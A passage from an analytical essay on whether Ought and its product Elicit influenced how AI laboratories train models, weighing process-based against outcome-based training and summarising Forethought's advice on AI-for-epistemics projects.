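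Some influence would leave no record. A drug company might have refused to buy a rival's product because its staff had learned from using Elicit to expect a quotation for every data point. A researcher might have taken opinions formed by Ought's experiments to a job at a laboratory. Elicit might also have discouraged developers, who could have concluded that hand-designed steps were not worth pursuing when it had to rebuild its fixed workflow around more flexible models in 2025.

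The public record contains no clear case of a laboratory changing how it trained a leading model because of Elicit. This does not prove that Elicit had no effect, but anyone who believes the effect was large has to rely on private evidence.

### Why training did not follow

Process-based training may have performed too poorly. DeepSeek tried step-level reward models and dropped them, and factored decomposition made Anthropic's model somewhat less accurate. OpenAI succeeded with step labels only in ranking finished solutions. But these experiments used questions with known answers, on which Ought expected outcome-based training to do well. They are good evidence that Ought was too hopeful about competing on such questions, but much weaker evidence about thirty-year forecasts.

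Size and timing mattered too. Ought and Elicit together have raised less than it costs to develop one leading general-purpose model. Elicit had been a company for only a year when OpenAI announced o1. A larger organisation with an earlier start might have trained a serious process-based rival.

The laboratories did not ignore the idea, even though its advocates were small organizations. OpenAI collected step labels on a large scale, and Anthropic publicly called process-oriented learning promising. Ought's small size better explains why it could not run the decisive experiment itself than why the laboratories moved away from process.

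The most convincing explanation is that Elicit, as a product built on other companies' models, could show that a certain way of combining models was useful, but not that a different way of training them would have worked better. To choose a training signal, a researcher needs to compare two models that start from the same place and differ only in the feedback they receive. Customer satisfaction with Elicit could not provide that comparison. As the underlying models improved, Elicit's success even became partly an argument for outcome training.

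This explanation fits the pattern since 2023. Explicit steps became more common in the software around models, whether or not Elicit contributed, while training moved away from them. The explanation is also compatible with the view that process-based training performs poorly, because the laboratories ran their own training experiments and found little reason to continue.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A laboratory would train two copies of a strong model, one on process and one on outcomes, and have experts judge their work on hard-to-verify tasks without knowing which was which. If the process-trained copy did clearly worse, that would be evidence against Ought's technical premise. If it did better and laboratories still ignored process training, the obstacle would be cost or incentives. No laboratory has published such a comparison for a leading model, and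 the judges would have no known answers to check the work against.

### Forethought's advice on what to build

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, has considered which projects that use AI to help people work out what is true are likely to have a lasting effect. Its *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) advises against projects that more computing power will make unnecessary and those that companies already have strong reasons to pursue. It gives making AI agents better at long tasks as an example of work to leave to industry.

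The essay does not discuss Elicit's product, but it criticises similar work. It gives automated, highly structured literature reviews, such as finding and combining randomised trials of medical treatments, as an example of a project that is not ambitious enough. A tool could do such work perfectly without speeding up important strategic thinking much. Ought would have agreed that literature review was only a starting point. The criticism is more serious for Elicit as a company, because systematic reviews became one of its main products and its move into policy is still a plan.

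Forethought was more positive about some of Ought's older interests. It recommended experiments on which arguments and ways of breaking down a question help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify. For forecasts more than a year ahead, it suggested practising on questions that resolve within 1 to 12 months. Researchers could learn which kinds of reasoning work on those questions, and might find, for example, that arguments from analogy tend to do badly. They could then apply these lessons to longer forecasts, as long as people could understand them. Researchers would be using outcomes to choose a process, then relying on that process where outcomes are missing. This assumes that reasoning that works over six months also works over thirty years.

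The essay also allows that a company's demonstration could "wake people up" to what AI could do for reasoning, even if the company later loses to richer competitors and its methods do not last. Forethought was unsure how well this works, because people may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is and pay little attention to a specialised demonstration. The laboratories' papers give some support to that doubt, since they cite Ought's arguments but not its product, Elicit.

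A later essay, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, gives a stronger reason to build early. As AI takes over more software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build good reasoning tools quickly. Computing power, users' trust and reliable ways to tell whether a tool is right will be scarce. People tend to stay with tools they already trust, so early products could shape later ones. That habit could help Elicit if Elicit deserves the trust, but it would also protect a mediocre tool that arrived first.

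Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but limited money might focus on publicly testing other people's tools, which costs less than building competing ones. By early 2025, Ought had ample money and was doing very little. It could in principle take on this testing, but its stake in Elicit would be a conflict of interest if it tested research assistants.
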